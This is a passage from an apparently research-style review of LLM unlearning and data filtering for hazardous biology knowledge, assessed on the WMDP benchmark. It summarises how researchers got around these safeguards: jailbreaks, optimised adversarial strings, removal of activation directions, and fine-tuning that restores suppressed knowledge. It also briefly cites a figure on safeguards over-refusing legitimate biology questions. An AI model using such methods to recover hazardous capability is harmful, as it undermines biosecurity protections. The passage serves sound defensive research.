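RMU does not stop a persistent user who can only type prompts. Deeb and Roger cite later work led by Nathaniel Li, the first author of the WMDP paper, in which people jailbroke RMU models with hand-written attacks, even though the models resisted many automated ones. That should not happen if the knowledge is gone. The original argument for unlearning was that a jailbroken model would have no hazardous knowledge to reveal, and defending RMU only for closed-weight models abandons that argument. The remaining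 claim is that the knowledge is hard to reach through the developer's service, which developers also claim for refusal training. RMU may still be a useful extra layer, but its value then depends on how well it resists jailbreaks, and tests with two prompts and one automated attack are too few to establish that.

### Do the recovery tests re-teach the model?

*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) raises a different objection, that some of these tests put knowledge into the model and then count it as recovered. This objection applies to some of the results above much more than to others.

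Their most direct target is the optimised text. Recording the right answers to 55% of roughly 1,300 four-choice questions takes about

1,300 × 2 bits × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits,

and the string that Łucki and colleagues used could carry about 1,500. So the string could, in theory, contain the answers. To show that this can happen, Feng and colleagues trained a small Llama model on the WMDP biology questions until it had memorised them, and optimised a string on that model. They then placed the string before the same questions for the original model, which had not memorised anything. Its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%.

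The string has room for the answers but doesn't necessarily contain them, since Łucki and colleagues optimised it on only six questions. However, the search also used the model from before unlearning as a guide, and that model had the answers. The 53.9% result is therefore weak evidence that RMU left the knowledge in place.

The objection is weaker for the ten retain-set examples. Feng and colleagues showed that training a model on questions about some invented authors improved its answers about other invented authors, whom it could not have known about. The questions must have shared patterns that helped the model guess the answers. WMDP has such patterns too, but the best score that O'Brien and colleagues got without showing a model the questions was 54.67%. The RMU model recovered to 61.6%, and it did so with ten examples, far fewer than the 100 or more that Feng and colleagues used. Such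 patterns may explain part of the recovery, but probably not most of it.

(Feng and colleagues quote a different number from Łucki and colleagues, 62.4%, as the result of training on five retain-set examples. In the original table those five examples come from the forget set, where the worry about re-teaching is more serious.)

Feng and colleagues did not test the removal of directions or weights, and it is hard to see how removing something from a model could teach it virology. Deeb and Roger designed their experiment to rule out re-teaching. As a check, they took a model that had never seen the random birthdays and trained it on some of them, and its accuracy on the rest never passed 31.2%. It is harder to be sure that WMDP questions are independent of each other, even after the overlapping ones are removed. Li and colleagues' own result is the most open to the objection that fine-tuning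 re-taught the knowledge, because they fine-tuned on the texts that the model was supposed to forget.

A recovered score on WMDP can overstate how much usable help an attacker has regained. Feng and colleagues found that, with the optimised text, the RMU model picked the right letter 53.9% of the time, but its accuracy was 26.3% when it had to write out an answer. Fine-tuned models showed a similar gap, particularly those unlearned with NPO. Their accuracy recovered when Feng and colleagues compared the probabilities of the letters, but much less when the comparison used the probabilities of the answers' full text. Łucki and colleagues had already found that some strings got their model to hold a conversation again, but its answers were often wrong and overconfident.

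The low scores that made unlearning look successful have the same weakness. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Pal, 2025) compared twelve methods on WMDP and concluded that multiple-choice accuracy often overstates their success because it ignores what the models write. In one experiment, Feng and colleagues searched for short strings that would draw out the right answer, and found it easier to get the model to write the answer in full after unlearning with NPO than before.

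### Tests in 2026

Researchers have recently mostly moved from asking whether the knowledge is still there to asking how fast someone could restore it. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) retrained models protected by ten earlier defences, including RMU and NPO, on WMDP biology. They varied the learning rate, which sets how large a change each training step makes. Some defences, including RMU, held at the lowest rate, but none held at every rate. The RMU model's score started at 25.9% and reached only 55.8% at the lowest rate before training stopped. It passed 60% at each of the four higher rates, after 1.3 to 2.3 times as many steps as the unprotected model needed.

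The re-teaching objection fully applies here. The unprotected model started at 48.2% and also passed 60%, so the training must have taught it something new, and the experiment cannot distinguish recovered knowledge from new knowledge. It does show that RMU would barely delay someone who has an open-weight model and suitable training data.

Rosati and colleagues also propose a defence that makes further training unstable, so that a model breaks down before it can relearn anything. They then prove that an attacker who understands any defence of this type, including their own, can restore fast training by making the model larger.

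Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, reported that a defence called BECON slowed the recovery of unlearned knowledge. BECON reshapes the model so that each step of harmful training achieves little. They added it to NPO on Zephyr-7B and retrained the model on biology texts from the forget set. Accuracy stayed at 26%, compared with 51% for NPO alone. In a test that varied the number of training examples, accuracy at the largest number reported was 36% with BECON and 63% without it.

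That is a large difference, but those tests varied the length of training and the amount of data, not the learning rate. Nguyen and colleagues did vary it in a separate experiment on harmful requests in general, and BECON's advantage almost vanished under the strongest attacks. They say that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it.

Even complete resistance to retraining would not show that the knowledge was gone. BECON makes a model hard to train on hazardous material, but such a model can still contain everything it knew before. To check, researchers would have to try changes that need no training, such as removing directions from the activations, which restored all of the accuracy that RMU had suppressed.

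## If the knowledge were absent, would the risk of misuse fall?

RMU mostly hides what a model knows, but a later method might remove it. An attacker could then no longer get the answers from that model, but could still look them up, supply them to the model, or use a different one. The attacker would lose the difference between the original model's help and that of the best substitute.

Suppose a novice completes a difficult written task 10% of the time with a search engine, and 40% of the time with a search engine and the original model. If the novice succeeds 35% of the time with the search engine and a model without the knowledge, removal lowers their success rate by 5 percentage points. If they succeed only 12% of the time, removal lowers it by 28 points. The model might score 25% on WMDP in both cases, so we can't tell from the score which case is closer to the truth.

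### Training without the texts

Filtering the training data is the surest way to get a model that lacks some knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, some with texts on dual-use biology and some without.

The filter has two stages. The first searches each training document for key terms, which a language model drew from the 24,453 documents in WMDP's forget set for biology. Any document that contains at least two of the terms goes on to the second stage, a classifier, which is a small model that estimates whether the text concerns the unwanted subject. The word search alone clears more than 91% of documents, so running the classifier took an estimated 0.83% of the computing used for training.

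O'Brien and colleagues used both stages only on the last 50 billion tokens of one model's training. Everywhere else they skipped the classifier and deleted every document that the word search flagged, because they preferred deleting too much to missing something. This removed about 8% of the main training data.

The filtered models scored at chance when they had to rate each WMDP answer separately, and they showed no loss of unrelated abilities. The researchers then fine-tuned them on the removed subject for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The models resisted this fine-tuning more than ten times as well as models with the best protections added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge. This is good evidence that it was absent, since unrelated training had restored most of what RMU hid.

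These models were small, though, and had not been trained to follow instructions. Even the unfiltered one was only 11 points above chance when it rated answers separately, so the filter had little to remove. The outcome measure was also based on WMDP, and the filter's key terms came from the papers behind WMDP's questions, so the result is weaker evidence about hazardous biology that WMDP doesn't cover.

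Filtering may work better in larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They compared removing individual tokens from the training data with removing whole documents. Their largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing. For document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. Both effects grew with model size.

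It is less clear how long the ignorance lasts. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 training steps is not very much, because anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing the filter's effect would cost less than $100 for someone who already had suitable texts. In their experiments, they left viral proteins out of the training data of models that predict protein sequences. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored performance for at most about $80.

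*DETER* (2026), which also uses medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge, reports that the knowledge returns much faster. In its largest models, of about a billion parameters, a filtered model caught up with an unfiltered one after further training on about 100,000 tokens of medical papers. Actively suppressing the subject during the original training raised that to about 2.1 million tokens. The paper measured how well the model predicted medical text, which may improve through vocabulary and style before the model has learned many facts. That could explain part of the gap between these figures and the 300 million tokens above.

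O'Brien and colleagues expect data to be the main bottleneck. Based on the cost of WMDP, they think a good collection of texts could cost tens of thousands of dollars and need expert help, and that truly hazardous material could be even harder to assemble. But an attacker with such a collection would already have the information, and retraining a model on the texts would only make that information easier to use.

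### With the passage in hand

An attacker may be able to supply the missing knowledge in the prompt instead of retraining the model. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then tested their models with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract.

On one reading, this defeats the purpose of filtering, because a model with a search tool can look up what it never learned. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *K-Bench*, found a similar problem with unlearning in agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. They placed invented personal details, such as dates of birth, in an agent's weights, its prompt or the database it searches. Unlearning methods that edit the weights can't remove details from the prompt or the database, and agents revealed details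 from those two places on 22% to 86% of queries. The experiment didn't test help with weapons, but the mechanism is the same, because in both cases the model gets the information from outside its weights.

In a footnote, O'Brien and colleagues give the other reading, that a person who can search could find the passage without the model. If so, the model adds little, and its success on the open-book test shouldn't cause much worry.

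The test can't show which of these readings is correct. Its questions were meant to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract, so anyone with the abstract didn't need a model. The test also didn't require finding the right paper, combining several papers, or applying them to a problem, and a model might help a great deal with those tasks.

Some evidence suggests that the risk would fall. On written tasks, the novices studied by Zhang and colleagues did far better with models and the internet than with the internet alone, so internet access did not make the models redundant. But those models had both stored facts and skill at finding and applying information, and the study did not separate the effects of the two. A filtered model would lack the facts but might keep most of the skill.

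A developer can also try to stop a model from using a passage supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues added circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text much as RMU does, and it prevented filtered models from answering even when the prompt included the abstract. All their defences failed when they both fine-tuned the model and gave it the abstract. Combining filtering with circuit breaking is therefore more promising for closed-weight models, whose users can't freely alter the weights.

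### Rebuilding harmful ability from harmless parts

A model trained without any hazardous texts would still learn ordinary chemistry, biology and programming. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* argues that this limits what any removal can achieve, because a capability comes from combining many pieces of knowledge, most of them harmless. A model that has lost one way of making a chemical might derive another from general chemistry. One that has lost a set of known software exploits might rebuild them from basic programming concepts. Removing the harmless knowledge as well would ruin the model for ordinary work.

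The paper offers this argument without an experiment to support it, and the argument is more convincing for some subjects than for others. A capable model could plausibly work out a software exploit, because it can examine the program and test each attempt. It can't work out by reasoning alone how a particular virus behaves in a particular kind of cell. Removal may therefore achieve more in biology than in cybersecurity. O'Brien and colleagues tested only biology, and their models were too weak to show much about whether a model can rebuild missing knowledge. As models get better at reasoning, missing facts should hold them back less.

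### What legitimate users lose

The knowledge WMDP covers is also useful to virologists, vaccine developers and people who defend computer networks. Li and colleagues reported how RMU affected the most closely related subjects in MMLU, a general-knowledge test.

| Model | Virology | Computer security | College biology | College computer science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 52.4% → 25.9% | 65.0% → 45.0% | 68.1% → 63.2% | 50.0% → 49.0% |
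| Yi-34B | 57.2% → 22.3% | 84.0% → 46.0% | 88.9% → 84.0% | 63.0% → 57.0% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 50.0% → 34.3% | 80.0% → 58.0% | 82.6% → 81.3% | 64.0% → 67.0% |

Two of the three models fell to about chance on introductory virology questions. The overall MMLU score doesn't show this damage because it averages over so many subjects.

Part of the problem is that the retain set, Wikipedia text on general subjects, doesn't distinguish hazardous virology from ordinary virology. Li and colleagues had collected retain sets on general biology and computing, but found that RMU worked better when the retain text was quite unlike the forget text. When the two were too similar, the model relearned what it was supposed to lose. So the texts that might best protect ordinary virology also tend to undo the unlearning.

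Filtering has the same problem. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss in high-school and college biology, but they left virology out of that check because it overlaps too much with WMDP. Filtering could therefore make a model much less useful to virologists even if, as they found, it does not damage unrelated abilities. More precise filters should help. Rathi and Radford found that, for the same loss of medical ability, removing tokens harmed general biology less than removing documents.

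Some of the losses could make a model less safe. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* points out that a model that doesn't understand security flaws in detail may fail to recognise and avoid them in new situations.

Li and colleagues propose serving two models. Ordinary users would get the unlearned one, while approved users, such as security professionals and virology researchers, would get the original under strict guidelines. Developers would have to verify who their customers are and what they intend. The approach would work only for closed-weight models, and it would exclude legitimate users who can't easily prove their credentials, such as students. It also would not reduce the risk of misuse by approved users.

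Unlearning suits this arrangement because the developer still has the original model. Filtering would normally require training a second model, but two proposals would avoid this. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving trusted users of a filtered model access to a database of the missing knowledge, which makes use of the open-book weakness. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) proposes confining the knowledge to one part of the network during training, so that the developer can delete that part from one copy and keep it in another. Its experiments used models of at most 254 million parameters and removed knowledge of Spanish or of Wikipedia's biology articles as stand-ins for hazardous knowledge.

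The burden that removing knowledge places on legitimate users should be compared with the burden of other safeguards. Mahato (2026), in *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, found that provider safeguards blocked 33.1% of legitimate biology questions sent to Claude Opus 4.8, and none of those sent to Gemini 3.5. Users who are refused at least know that something is missing, while a model whose virology knowledge has been removed may simply give them a wrong answer.

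### The missing trial

A direct test would give some people the original model and others the same model without the hazardous knowledge, then compare how well they do. Nobody appears to have published one. *LLM Novice Uplift* and the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues both compared people who had models with people who had only the internet. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares human studies of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear uplift from 2023 to 2026, and none of those it describes appears to have used an unlearned or filtered model.

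Mahato's title uses "uplift" to mean a change in benchmark results under different safeguards, although the word might suggest such a study. Mahato states that the work did not measure human capability or any reduction in biological risk.

The closest thing to a trial is in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which compares Beam, an open-weight model trained on filtered data, with Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. The comparison involved twenty people and found no significant difference, but a trial this small could miss a large effect. The two models also differ in many other ways. The filtering that Reflection AI describes targeted duplicates, personal data and sexual content, and left filters for individual harms for later, so the result is not evidence about the effect of removing biological knowledge.

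Any such trial would have to account for the other models available. Reflection AI judges Beam's risk against comparable open-weight models that people can already download. By the same reasoning, removing knowledge from one model protects little while an equally capable model that still has it is freely available. Removal would matter most in a model much more capable than the alternatives, but the published filtering experiments all used models that were much less capable.
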